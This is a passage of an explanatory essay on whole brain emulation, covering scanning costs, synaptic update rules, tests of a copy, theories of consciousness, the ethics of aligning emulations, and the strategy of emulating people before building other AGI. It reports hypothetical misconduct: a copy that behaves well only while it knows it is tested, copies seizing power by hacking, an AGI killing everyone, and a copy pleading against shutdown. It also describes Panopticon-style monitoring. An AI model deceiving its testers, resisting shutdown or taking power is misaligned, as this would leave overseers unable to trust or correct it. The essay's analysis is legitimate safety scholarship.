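| Microscope-years for a human brain | 190,000 | 900,000 | 16,000 |
| Rough cost in dollars | 100 billion | no estimate | 4 billion |
| Kinds of protein it can label | 1 or 2 per section | 4 to 6 at a time, up to 20 in repeated rounds | the same |

The first column scales up a plan for imaging the mouse brain, in which 20 electron microscopes would run for about four years. The second uses the rate from an experiment that imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, which is 1.3 cubic millimetres a year for one microscope.

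The third column is much more speculative. A faster type of light microscope exists, but it isn't sharp enough to trace every neuron. The estimate depends on engineers combining its 56-fold higher speed with the sharpness of the slower method, which nobody has done. Four billion dollars is also about what 16,000 such microscopes would cost at today's prices of up to 250,000 dollars each, so the estimate seems to leave out staff, chemicals and data storage. According to the memo, an AI model mostly wrote the appendices behind the more detailed cost figures.

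Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, extrapolates from the mouse to estimate that the first human wiring diagram would cost about 100 billion dollars, and each later one tens of billions. These figures assume current equipment prices and almost fully automatic tracing. The 25-fold gap between the estimates of 4 billion and 100 billion dollars suggests that the price is very uncertain.

Tracing used to look even more expensive than imaging. Software sometimes splits one neuron or merges two, and people have to find these errors. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Google Research's PATHFINDER, an AI tool trained to recognise the shapes of real neurons, cuts the human work about 80-fold. That would still leave a year's work for nearly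 two million people, but the trend is encouraging. The research organisation E11 Bio is trying to make tracing easier by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels, so that software can tell neighbours apart.

Schons calculates that a human wiring diagram would cost a billion dollars if the price per neuron fell to one cent. The current price is around 100 dollars per neuron in small animals, and in rodents the checking alone costs about 1,000 dollars per neuron.

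### From structure to behaviour

As with the worm, emulators would need to know what each part does as well as how the parts connect. Different receptor proteins look the same under an electron microscope. Expansion microscopy is better for telling them apart because technicians can stain particular proteins with fluorescent dyes. Staining twenty proteins may be enough, but Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron might require hundreds. Each extra round of staining adds time and cost.

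The stains also have to be right the first time, because the tissue no longer exists after the scan and emulators can't go back to measure a protein they missed. The memo recommends first scanning and emulating at least one complete mouse brain, and probably many, to find out which measurements matter.

Activity recordings could fill some gaps for a small animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect single-cell recordings of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They suggest learning how structure relates to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and using that to infer how the cells in a larger brain behave. This is probably the only practical route to a human emulation, though nobody knows how well a relation learned from fish will hold for people.

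It is also a drawback for anyone who wants to copy an individual. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains, and considers copying one person's memories and personality a further, more speculative step.

### Update rules

Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs from moment to moment. They know much less about the update rules by which experience changes neurons and synapses. According to the memo, these rules are the critical uncertainty for the whole project.

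| Process | Typical timescale |
|---|---|
| A neuron responds to its inputs | milliseconds |
| A synapse briefly strengthens or weakens with use | a fraction of a second to seconds |
| A synapse changes its strength lastingly | minutes to hours |
| New synapses form and old ones disappear | days to weeks |

The slower processes involve more of the cell's chemistry. *Evolution of memory system‐related genes* explains that short-term memory needs no new proteins, but long-term memory requires the cell to switch on genes, make proteins and build new synapses. Sleep, hormones, stress and drugs influence these steps.

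Simple models of learning leave out most of this. A common one, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. If w is the strength of the synapse and Δt is the gap between the two impulses, then

Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ) when the sender fires first

Δw = −B × e^(−Δt/τ) when the receiver fires first

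A and B set the size of the changes, and τ sets how close together the impulses must be. A perfect scan could reveal w but would not directly reveal A, B or τ, because they describe how the synapse changes, and a destructive scan records each synapse only once. Researchers can watch living synapses change in a dish, but neurons in a dish may not behave as they do in a brain.

Small errors in these numbers could have large effects. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 100 units, and that once a second it gains one unit and loses one unit, so it stays at 100. If the emulation makes each gain 1 per cent too large, the synapse will be only 0.6 units too strong after a minute, but its strength will have doubled after 10,000 seconds, which is less than three hours. Real neurons can counteract such drift, but they do so through further update rules, which emulators would also have to get right.

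To learn the rules, researchers would need many measurements of how each type of neuron, starting in a given state and receiving given inputs, changes over time. The memo proposes growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and destroying them at set times to examine their molecules. It estimates that a million measurements would cost about 100 million dollars and a hundred million would cost 5 to 10 billion dollars. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation would need. Simulating the molecules in a computer would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times more per measurement.

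This work might need to be done only once. The memo argues that people differ mostly in their wiring and share most of their update rules. But it also cites evidence that small molecular differences matter, such as a variant of a single gene, COMT, that affects how people think. Emulators could easily read a person's genes, but they would then need to predict how each variant alters learning, which is much harder.

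The memo argues that slightly wrong update rules would change someone's personality, citing antidepressants, which alter emotional responses, and benzodiazepines, sedatives that impair memory. It cites patients who can still think and speak after losing a lot of brain tissue as a sign that errors in the moment-to-moment rules matter less. This contrast is weaker than it looks. Benzodiazepines strengthen fast inhibitory signals between neurons, so their effects suggest that errors in the moment-to-moment rules could also alter a person. Losing part of a brain is also different from having every neuron in it respond slightly wrongly. Still, the examples make it plausible that a flawed copy would seem coherent but differ from the original in mood, judgement or the ability to learn.

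### What a frozen emulation could do

People building an emulation could avoid the problem by leaving out the slow changes. The connections in this frozen emulation would stay as they were when the brain was scanned. It could recognise faces, retrieve old memories and answer a question. If it included the brief changes that synapses undergo when used, it might also keep a telephone number in mind for a few seconds.

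An emulation in which nothing lasting can change could not remember a conversation afterwards, learn a new skill or permanently change its mind. The memo predicts that its behaviour would stay plausible for only seconds or minutes. That may be too pessimistic, because people with severe amnesia can hold a sensible conversation without forming new lasting memories. But their synapses still change, and many of them can learn new skills, so they are not a close match for such an emulation.

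Such an emulation could be useful for short tasks, because its operators could restart it from the same state as often as they liked and ask it a different question each time. It would be little use for work that takes a day, such as reading a long report and forming a view of it. Schons says any viable emulation must include changes in wiring.

### Models trained on brain recordings

Some research groups train AI models on recordings from living people instead of scanning dead tissue. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a model that predicts how the human brain responds to almost any sight or sound, and calls it a "digital twin" of neural activity. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a larger effort. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to train a model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging,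 collected from roughly 100 people over five years.

The project combines two ways of measuring brain activity because neither is precise about both location and timing. Powerful MRI scanners locate activity to within about a millimetre but can't follow rapid changes. A helmet that measures the magnetic fields of active neurons follows changes by the millisecond but can't locate them well. In Chan (2026), *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, one of the researchers says that using only one method would lose important information. The team was waiting for ethical approval to recruit participants when the article appeared.

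Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) hypothesises that a model made to match both kinds of recording and the participants' behaviour may reveal brain activity in finer detail than either method can measure, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. Work in mice gives this some support. Neuroscience News' *Digital Mouse Brain Twin Offers New Window Into Neural Function* describes a model of the visual cortex, trained on 900 minutes of recordings, that could also predict the types and locations of neurons. But that model learned from the activity of individual neurons, whereas the human recordings blur thousands of cells together, since a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons. Even perfect recordings of every cell can fit several different wirings, and blurred recordings fit far more. The Stanford model may fill in details typical of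 human brains, but it has little chance of recovering those peculiar to one person.

Personalised models exist, but they are cruder still. *总编辑圈点丨覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026) reports that an international team has built "digital twin brains" of 6,986 people to study ageing and dementia. Each model divides the brain into 90 regions, averaging nearly a billion neurons each. The team adjusted each model until its simulated MRI signals resembled those of the person at rest, but has not yet tested whether the twins can predict how a person's brain will change.

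All these models are simulations, not emulations, and they omit anything that didn't affect the recordings. If the participants at Stanford share the hours equally, each will spend about 140 hours in the scanners, and a memory or conviction that never comes up in that time will leave little trace in the data. None of the models includes rules for how synapses change over the years. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether such models will explain how brains work. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covers an exchange between Bing Brunton, who led the digital sphinx study, and Patrick Mineault about that question and about whether an explanation would also have to include the body.

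### How to test a copy

Testers could start by building the model from one part of a recording of brain activity and checking whether it predicts the rest. Researchers have prepared such a test for young zebrafish by recording 70,000 neurons in a single fish and then scanning the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. A high score can mislead because brain activity often changes slowly. A program that always predicts no change from the previous moment may also score well, so a good model has to beat it. In humans, recordings of single cells come only from the small areas where doctors have a medical reason to place electrodes.

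A more demanding test is to interfere with the brain and the model in the same way and compare their responses, since models with the wrong wiring often fail when someone silences or stimulates a cell. Few such experiments are possible in people, but a volunteer could, for example, take a sedative before the scan, and testers could later check whether simulating the drug had a similar effect on the copy.

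Behaviour is easier to test. Before the scan, the person could write down the answers to private questions and seal them. If there were 20 questions with ten plausible answers each, someone guessing at random would get ten or more right about once in 140,000 attempts, so a copy that did this well would almost certainly have some of the person's memories. Testers could also present situations that the person had never faced, where imitation is hardest. But correct answers to private questions would not show that the copy had kept the person's character, and nobody can write down in advance how they would react to every new situation.

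Slow changes are the hardest to check, because errors in the update rules appear only with time. To be 95 per cent sure that the chance of a serious change in character is below one in 1,000 per day, testers would need to observe about 3,000 days without one. They could run 100 copies for 30 days each, but that would miss any fault that takes longer than a month to appear.

Testers would also need to know which changes in the copy count as faults, because people change their minds and two runs of the same brain would diverge anyway through noise and chaos. If the original were still alive, testers could compare the copy with the person month by month, or ask what the person thought of its decisions. Neither is possible, because scanning ends the person's life before the copy's begins. If the copy gave up a lifelong belief after a year, friends might find this out of character, but nobody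 could establish whether the person would have done the same.

Animal experiments could supply part of the missing evidence. Researchers could train some mice to run a maze, leave their littermates untrained, scan and emulate both groups, and see whether only the copies of the trained mice know the route. They could then teach the copies a second maze and compare their progress with that of living littermates. Similar progress would be good evidence that the copies' update rules for learning mazes were about right. No animal offers a comparable test for human convictions, which develop over decades.

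## Whether a working copy would be conscious

An emulation of a human brain might talk, remember and decide as the original person would, yet have no experiences. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, and perhaps there is nothing it is like to be the copy.

Unlike the other kinds of resistance, a lack of conscious experience need not change how the copy behaves. To tell whether a copy was conscious, people would need to know what consciousness depends on, and experts disagree about that.

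### Searle on simulating a brain and producing a mind

Searle denies that a program could give a computer a mind, but he doesn't deny that a computer could simulate a brain. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* treats these as separate questions.

1. Can a digital computer simulate the operations of the brain?
2. Is the mind a computer program?
3. Is the brain a digital computer?

Searle accepts that computers can simulate the brain, in the sense that they can also simulate the weather or the New York stock market. His appeal to Church's thesis doesn't establish this, but he is not claiming that brains resist simulation.

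Searle answers no to the second question because of his Chinese Room argument. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese symbols. By following the rules, the person gives sensible written answers to questions in Chinese without understanding the language. The person has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. Critics usually reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that any understanding would belong to the whole.

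Searle answers the third question by arguing that nothing is a computer in itself. He says the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, under a clever enough labelling of its molecules. If computation depends on an observer's labels and consciousness does not, consciousness can't be computation.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) answer that a labelling of this kind fits only the sequence of events that occurred. A system that really runs a program would also have responded correctly to other inputs, and its states must affect what it does next. Searle grants that a stricter definition might exclude the wall, but maintains that computation still depends on an observer. This seems wrong for an emulation, because changing the stored strength of a synapse will change how the emulation responds, however anyone labels its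 states.

Critics of machine consciousness often compare a simulated brain to a simulated storm, which gets nothing wet. The comparison assumes that consciousness is more like rain than like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform, as a commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* observes. Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation must identify what relevant causal structure it lacks. They don't claim that every brain simulation would be conscious.

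### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) does identify a missing structure. It equates an experience with the pattern of causes and effects inside a physical system. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how far the parts of the system constrain one another's past and future states, beyond what they would do if divided into independent groups. A network in which signals only flow forwards has a Φ of zero, so IIT implies that it has no experience.

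A simulation can reproduce a system's behavior without reproducing how its parts act on each other. For example, two electrical units, A and B, might be wired so that each copies the other's last state at every tick. If A starts on and B starts off, they swap states each time, and cutting either wire changes what the pair does. A computer can reproduce the sequence exactly by storing two digits and swapping them. But the memory cells that hold the digits affect each other only through a processor, which reads and rewrites them with the same circuits it uses for other programs.

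In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) applied integrated information theory (IIT) to pairs of systems built from simple on-off units, in which one system was a basic computer that simulated the other perfectly. According to IIT, the two systems did not have the same experience, whatever the simulated system did. Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating the neurons, without reproducing the person's experience.

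In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, and Christof Koch suspect that a computer running a detailed brain simulation would divide into many tiny systems with low Φ, because each part of a digital circuit connects to only a few others. They compare the brain simulation to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer.

On this theory, better software would not make the emulation conscious, but different hardware might. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious as people are. The same emulation might therefore be conscious on a machine with a separate physical part for every neuron but not on ordinary graphics chips.

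An unconscious emulation would still insist that it was conscious, through the same steps as the original person. If those steps can produce a false belief in the copy, it is unclear why we should trust them in the person. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, also finds tensions in how IIT treats self-knowledge, though he doesn't reject the theory outright. Its defenders can reply that consciousness depends on what a system is, and that behaviour, including speech, is a poor guide to it. This reply is consistent, but it means nothing an emulation did could count as evidence against the theory.

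### Theories that tie consciousness to life

In his 2025 article *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living things can be conscious, though not necessarily all of them.

1. The brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting the predictions when they are wrong.
2. Some predictions concern the state of the body, and they serve mainly to keep it alive. Emotion and the sense of self may depend on these.
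3. The work of staying alive continues inside each cell. A neuron constantly rebuilds its own parts and maintains its own boundary, which a computer doesn't do.
4. There is therefore no clear line between the living material and the processes that run on it, and experience probably depends on both.

An emulation could calculate a neuron's metabolism in great detail, but it wouldn't metabolise anything. If Seth is right, it would therefore lack consciousness, however closely its behaviour matched the original's.

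Seth also argues that brain function is hard to separate from brain tissue. Nitric oxide, a signalling gas, passes freely through cell membranes, so an artificial neuron would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some impulses seem to protect neurons from a build-up of damaging chemicals. These are serious problems for building a replacement neuron but less serious for a simulation. It can represent the gas as a spreading concentration and the build-up as another variable in each cell, although this takes more computing.

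Seth accepts that computers can simulate any mechanism at least roughly, and that a good enough simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, because intelligence is a matter of what a system does. He leaves open whether some biological forms of intelligence will always be beyond what computers can do. If so, an emulation would fail at something people can do, and testers could look for that failure.

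Critics have focused on the claim about experience. Bradford Saad collects several replies in *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*. Leonard Dung points out that Seth needs a feature that consciousness requires and that only living things can have. Matthias Michel doubts that Seth has found one, since yeast and sponges also regulate themselves, and people under general anaesthesia keep breathing. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to life.

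Seth admits that his case isn't conclusive, but he thinks his view is no more speculative than its main rival because every known conscious system is alive. However, every uncontroversial example also has neurons, a body and an evolutionary history, so we can't tell from these examples which feature matters.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru proposed a related view, biological computationalism, in December 2025. Research in Estonia's *Biological computation* (2026) presents it as a third path between treating the mind as abstract information processing and tying it to living bodies. According to Closer to Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, the view makes two main claims. The first is that the brain's computations span many inseparable scales because this saves energy. The second is that brains combine discrete computations with continuous ones, which depend on the brain's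 fluid material. SciTechDaily's *The Brain's Strange Way of Computing Could Explain Consciousness* concludes that builders of a conscious machine would then need to find "the right kind of computing matter" rather than the right program.

As a theory of experience, this implies that a digital emulation would compute in the wrong way to be conscious. The emulation might also fail to behave like the person if inseparable scales meant that every molecular detail affected behaviour, because emulation requires a level below which detail can be ignored. The fly model is some evidence against that, since very crude neurons were enough to predict feeding and grooming. Seth describes statistical measures that could test it more directly, by checking whether finer detail improves predictions of large-scale brain activity. The claim about continuous computation is less of a threat, because noise limits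 how precisely a brain can use continuous quantities.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument that this is true of conscious experience.

1. Surgeons replace one of a person's neurons with a silicon chip that responds to every input as the neuron would. They continue until the whole brain is silicon.
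2. The person's behaviour never changes, because each chip does its neuron's job.
3. Suppose that the final silicon brain has no experience. Then experience either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually.
4. If it vanished, swapping one neuron switched off a whole field of experience. No known law of nature has such a sudden jump.
5. If it faded, there was a halfway stage. Chalmers calls the person at this stage Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe says, and believes, that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he experiences only a tepid pink. He is rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
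6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so the silicon brain is probably conscious.

In a second version, the surgeons install a silicon circuit beside the part of the brain it copies, with a switch between them. If silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch could make an apple look blue instead of red. The person would notice nothing, even while staring at the apple as its apparent color changed back and forth. Chalmers presents both versions as plausibility arguments, not proofs.

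Searle imagines instead that as the chips go in, the patient goes blind and wants to cry out, but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." This patient has correct beliefs but can't voice them. Chalmers answers that the patient's new belief would need some basis in the brain, and the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before. Searle's version therefore avoids the argument only by requiring beliefs to change without any change in how the brain works, which is hard to accept.

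A better reply is Ned Block's objection, reported by Seth, that the argument begs the question. If experience depends on the material, Joe's experience will change during the surgery, but he need not experience it as changing. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, similarly thinks that introspection could miss a real difference. Joe would say the same words whatever he experienced, so anyone who distrusts the finished silicon brain when it claims to be conscious has little reason to trust Joe. The argument then depends on how reliable introspection would be in a situation nobody has been in.

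Defenders of IIT can accept that the silicon brain is conscious if its chips affect one another as the neurons did. But in an emulation on an ordinary computer, each processor updates many neurons in turn, instead of each neuron having its own chip. Chalmers extends his argument to such cases. He imagines tiny people replacing the neurons, then taking over one another's tasks until one person does all the work from written records. Defenders of IIT have to accept that somewhere in this series experience would fade, as Joe's does, or suddenly vanish, while behaviour stayed the same.

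Supporters of biological theories can deny that any chip could do a neuron's whole job. Chalmers replies that his principle would still be true, because it covers only systems with the same organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, also notes that the principle could hold even if only neurons and similar cells can have that organisation. So Chalmers's argument can't show that a conscious silicon copy is possible. But the biological theorists' objection is about function, and it implies that a silicon copy would behave wrongly.

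None of these positions is generally accepted. Saad notes that only about a third of respondents to a 2020 survey of philosophers accepted functionalism, and some of them may not apply it to experience.

### What missing consciousness would mean for safety

| View | What experience depends on | Would an emulation on an ordinary computer be conscious? | Could it behave like the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
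| Functionalism | How the parts affect one another | Yes, if detailed enough | Yes |
| Searle | Something in brains that a program alone can't supply | Not because of its program | Yes |
| IIT | The causal structure of the hardware | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Seth | Being alive | Very unlikely | Probably, but perhaps not in every way |

The last column matters most for a safety plan. If consciousness makes no difference to behaviour, a copy without it would give the same advice, keep the same promises and refuse the same orders as a conscious copy, so it would be no less useful and no more dangerous.

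Consciousness might instead affect behaviour. Perhaps people avoid cruelty partly because they feel distress at another person's pain. If a copy without that feeling were crueller than the original, behavioural tests should reveal it. Orchestrated objective reduction also predicts a difference in behaviour, since on that theory conscious events affect how neurons fire. If the copy avoided cruelty anyway, because it correctly calculated what a distressed person's neurons would do, it would be as safe as a copy that felt the distress.

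Tests can miss any kind of error in an emulation, so a lack of consciousness wouldn't create a new obstacle to using emulations for safety. It would matter far more to a volunteer who hoped to live on as the copy.

### Whether making a copy safe would wrong it

Kent (2019) says in *Replication Ethics* that emulations without consciousness presumably have no ethical weight. Conscious ones would raise a harder problem. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that aligning an emulation (making its goals fit human values) could seriously wrong it.

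The main example is a fictional emulation called Emma. In 2080 a company named OpenMind builds her from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is an incoherent average of them all, and engineers adjust her by trial and error until she can think clearly. They then test and reshape her goals for just under two calendar years, which she experiences as about 10 million years.

Emulating Emma for 10 million years would cost 1.75 quadrillion dollars at 2026 hardware prices, even using the lower estimate of 175 million dollars a year for one emulation. Early emulations would probably go through much less. But Bradley and Saad don't offer Emma as a forecast, and someone could be wronged in far less time.

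They describe ten possible wrongs: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Destruction, deception and brainwashing are especially relevant to a plan that depends on testing copies of trusted people.

OpenMind routinely deletes copies of Emma during testing. Most people think that destroying a person is seriously wrong without a special excuse, such as self-defence. Bradley and Saad reject self-defence as an excuse here because many of the deleted copies were too confused to threaten anyone, and because OpenMind created the danger itself. Keeping backups wouldn't solve the problem unless someone guaranteed that they would never be deleted.

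Even careful testers would face this objection, because restarting a copy thousands of times to estimate how likely it is to make one choice would end thousands of short lives. Kent asks whether living the same life many times is worth more than living it once. If not, ending many identical copies might not be much worse than ending one. But he assumes that the copies stay identical, and emulations with their own random noise would soon diverge.

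Deception is harder to avoid, because a copy that knows it is in a test can behave well until its release. OpenMind therefore makes Emma believe she has escaped, and gives her fake opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies. Bradley and Saad argue that deceiving someone on this scale, mainly for other people's benefit, is wrong. They doubt Emma's consent could excuse it, since engineers shaped the mind that would consent.

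That doubt is weaker when the copy comes from one adult who agreed to the tests before the scan, just as patients in drug trials agree that they may receive a placebo without knowing it. But the copy might later change its mind, and testers couldn't ask whether it still consented without revealing that it might be in a test.

The third wrong is brainwashing. When Emma begins to think that humans should not dominate AI systems, OpenMind deletes the belief. It also repeatedly makes her feel stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. Copying a decent person has an advantage here, because the aim is to preserve that person's values. The advantage would disappear if the copy's character drifted, because its operators would then have to alter its mind, switch it off or leave a possibly dangerous copy running. If the first emulations are generic, they will also be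 more like Emma than like a faithful copy of one volunteer.

OpenMind might try to compensate Emma with large amounts of pleasure. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's reply that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her in the nose. A pleasant life for a later copy doesn't make up for harm to an earlier one either. The company could argue that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations even worse, but if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they used as an excuse. Bradley and Saad don't claim such treatment could never be justified, and preventing a catastrophe for humanity would be a much stronger justification than commercial competition.

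Uncertainty about consciousness weakens their argument less than one might expect. They think it reasonable to give Emma at least a 50 per cent chance of being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, 10 million years of mistreatment would amount to an expected 100,000 years. Someone convinced by IIT or Seth might choose a lower figure, but that much confidence is hard to justify when experts are so divided.

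Choosing hardware that would be unconscious according to IIT would protect emulations only if IIT is true. Even an unconscious copy of a person would plead not to be switched off. Seth worries that people who learn to ignore apparently conscious machines may become less sensitive to real suffering, and that people who care for such machines may neglect humans and animals who need help.

Bradley and Saad recommend delaying systems like Emma until developers have resolved these problems. Waiting would hurt the emulation-first strategy, which depends on emulations arriving first.

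## The proposal to build brain emulations before other advanced AI

Suppose engineers can faithfully emulate people's brains. Whether they should hurry to do so before anyone builds other advanced AI depends on what the emulations would do and on what the research would help others build in the meantime.

### The case for emulating first

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman begin with the danger they hope to avoid from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Anyone with such a program could copy it onto every available computer, perhaps billions of times. The copies could run on faster hardware, coordinate more easily than people do and design better versions of themselves. A system this powerful would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and Salamon and Shulman think most ways of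 doing so would kill everyone.

A copied person would already have human goals. Eth (2017) points out in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that engineers would therefore not have to specify a value such as fairness in terms a computer can use.

People also have long experience judging other people. Psychologists and psychiatrists could screen a copy for antisocial tendencies, which nobody knows how to do reliably for an unfamiliar kind of mind. Eth adds that a bad copy would at first be only about as capable as a bad person, and none of the seven billion people alive when he wrote had taken over the world.

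Because emulations would resemble humans, developers could prepare safeguards before the technology existed. Salamon and Shulman imagine an operator who repeatedly tests a copy from the same starting state, then gives it a narrow role in a larger system that behaves more predictably than any individual. They compare this arrangement to the Panopticon, a prison design in which guards can watch every inmate, and accept that moral objections might prevent its use. One objection would be that it involves the mistreatment Bradley and Saad describe.

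Emulation could also give a careful developer more time to make later AI safe. Salamon and Shulman recall that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building an atomic bomb. If a project with that lead could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of thinking time. At five times human speed, about the most that current chips would allow, a four-year lead would give them only 20 years, and a six-month lead two and a half. That would still help, but each copy would be so expensive to run that there would be few of them.

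### A stage on the way to other AI

Salamon and Shulman don't expect a world of emulations to last. If living researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so the research would end either in AGI or in a permanent halt. They list four stable outcomes: totalitarian rule, human extinction, a controlled "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and an uncontrolled one. They think developing emulation first probably improves the odds of a good outcome, but are much less sure that anyone could make it come first.

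Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) raises the difficulty that this plan would take humanity through two dangerous transitions instead of one. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition but has an unclear effect on the total risk of both.

Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AGI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the transition to emulations carries a 10 per cent risk. If the later transition from emulations to AGI carries a risk s, the chance of surviving both transitions is 0.9 × (1 − s). This exceeds the 70 per cent chance of surviving the direct route only if s is below about 22 per cent. Emulations would therefore have to reduce the risk of the transition to AGI by roughly a quarter for the two routes to be equally safe.

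Eth thinks brain emulations could make advanced AI safer. A team of intelligent and ethical emulations would be better placed than living people to build AGI safely. They could also supply an AI with far more examples of human judgement to learn from. Salamon and Shulman add that emulated people would speed up along with computers, so AI experiments would not seem to them to be getting faster, which would help them keep track of the programs they were testing.

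According to the guide, Bostrom thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that people can solve the AI control problem, and who worries less about brain-inspired AI, a second transition, or a world with many competing powers. He also thinks it makes more sense if emulation and AGI are likely to arrive at about the same time.

### What could go wrong with copied people

A decent person might not stay decent with the powers of an emulation. Salamon and Shulman warn that a "clan" of copies of one person could take over by hacking or economic success. Eth replies that early emulations would probably be more ethical than average, because most people would rather copy someone more ethical than themselves than someone less ethical. But a company or government that owned the first scanner might choose someone loyal. Eth also suggests copying people from diverse cultures,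 which seems a better safeguard, since the emulations could watch one another.

The owner of the hardware could also coerce a copy. Salamon and Shulman note that a person might save a copy of themselves when they were most productive and restart from it whenever their mood changed. A dictator could do the same to keep someone's goals fixed, deleting every version that began to object. Careful testing depends on the same ability to restart a copy, so developers can't simply remove it and would need laws or outside supervision to limit how operators used it.

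Copies might change their own values by accident while trying to become more intelligent. Salamon and Shulman say that edited brains could become inhuman quickly. Eth answers that emulations would be careful because they would not want to become people they would dislike. Care might not be enough, because small risks add up. If each edit had a 2 per cent chance of spoiling someone's values without anyone noticing, those values would have only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 edits. Keeping an unedited copy to judge the results would help if it could still understand what its more intelligent successor was doing.

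Even if nobody edited a copy's values, competition could erode them. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which Eth discusses, describes an economy in which emulations are cheaper to hire than people. Employers copy the most profitable workers, even if others are more ethical. Salamon and Shulman cite an essay by Bostrom about a world where engineers can separate job skills from the rest of a personality. Workers with only those skills might then outcompete whole people.

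Hanson expects most emulations to be more patient, more law-abiding and better at coordinating than people today, which would help them avoid building dangerous AI. He also expects fiercer competition, which might push companies to skip precautions. An emulation economy could not begin until running an emulation cost less than a human worker's wages, and at first it would cost far more.

A world run by emulations could also be fragile. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that a few big bombs could destroy the whole population of uploads.

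The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions whether a human copy would be more trustworthy than an AI system. Researchers can examine the internal states of language models in more detail than those of people, and they will have put far more work into designing and testing those models. A copied human would also be in a situation that no human has ever faced. This is a good reason not to trust a copy automatically. But people have thousands of years of evidence about what humans want and only a few years of evidence about AI, so the comparison is closer than the memo suggests.

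### Bostrom's ranking of the routes

In 2014 Bostrom compared several ways of reaching AI more intelligent than people in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*.

| Route | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
| Improve human intelligence first, for example by genetic engineering | Perhaps the most attractive, because more competent people would oversee the later change to AI |
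| Design AI mathematically from first principles | Better than brain-inspired AI, because the designers would have to understand what they were building |
| Emulate a brain | Needs no deep theoretical breakthrough, but would probably produce a distorted mind first, and brain-inspired AI before that |
| Build brain-inspired AI | Undesirable, because developers could succeed without fully understanding it |
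| Rely on huge computing power, for example to evolve programs | Undesirable for the same reason |

Eth reports that in *Superintelligence* Bostrom ranked brain-inspired AI as less safe than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. Brain-inspired AI would be messier than designed AI, and so harder to align with human values, and it would lack the compassion that an emulation inherits. Bostrom seemed undecided between the other two but later implied that he preferred designed AI, because it would involve only one transition.

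His preference for designed AI depends partly on its designers understanding it. Today's language models are trained using enormous amounts of data and computing power, and their makers only partly understand them. In that respect they are closer to the last row of the table than to the second, so this reason for preferring them to emulations is weaker than it looked in 2014.

### Eth's answer: nanoscale probes

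Eth accepts that brain-inspired AI is the worst option and represents the problem as a J-shaped curve. As an AI becomes more like a human brain, its expected safety first falls, because it gets messier, and then rises well above the starting point as it acquires human values. Someone trying to build an emulation could easily get stuck at the lowest point of the curve, with brain-inspired AI.

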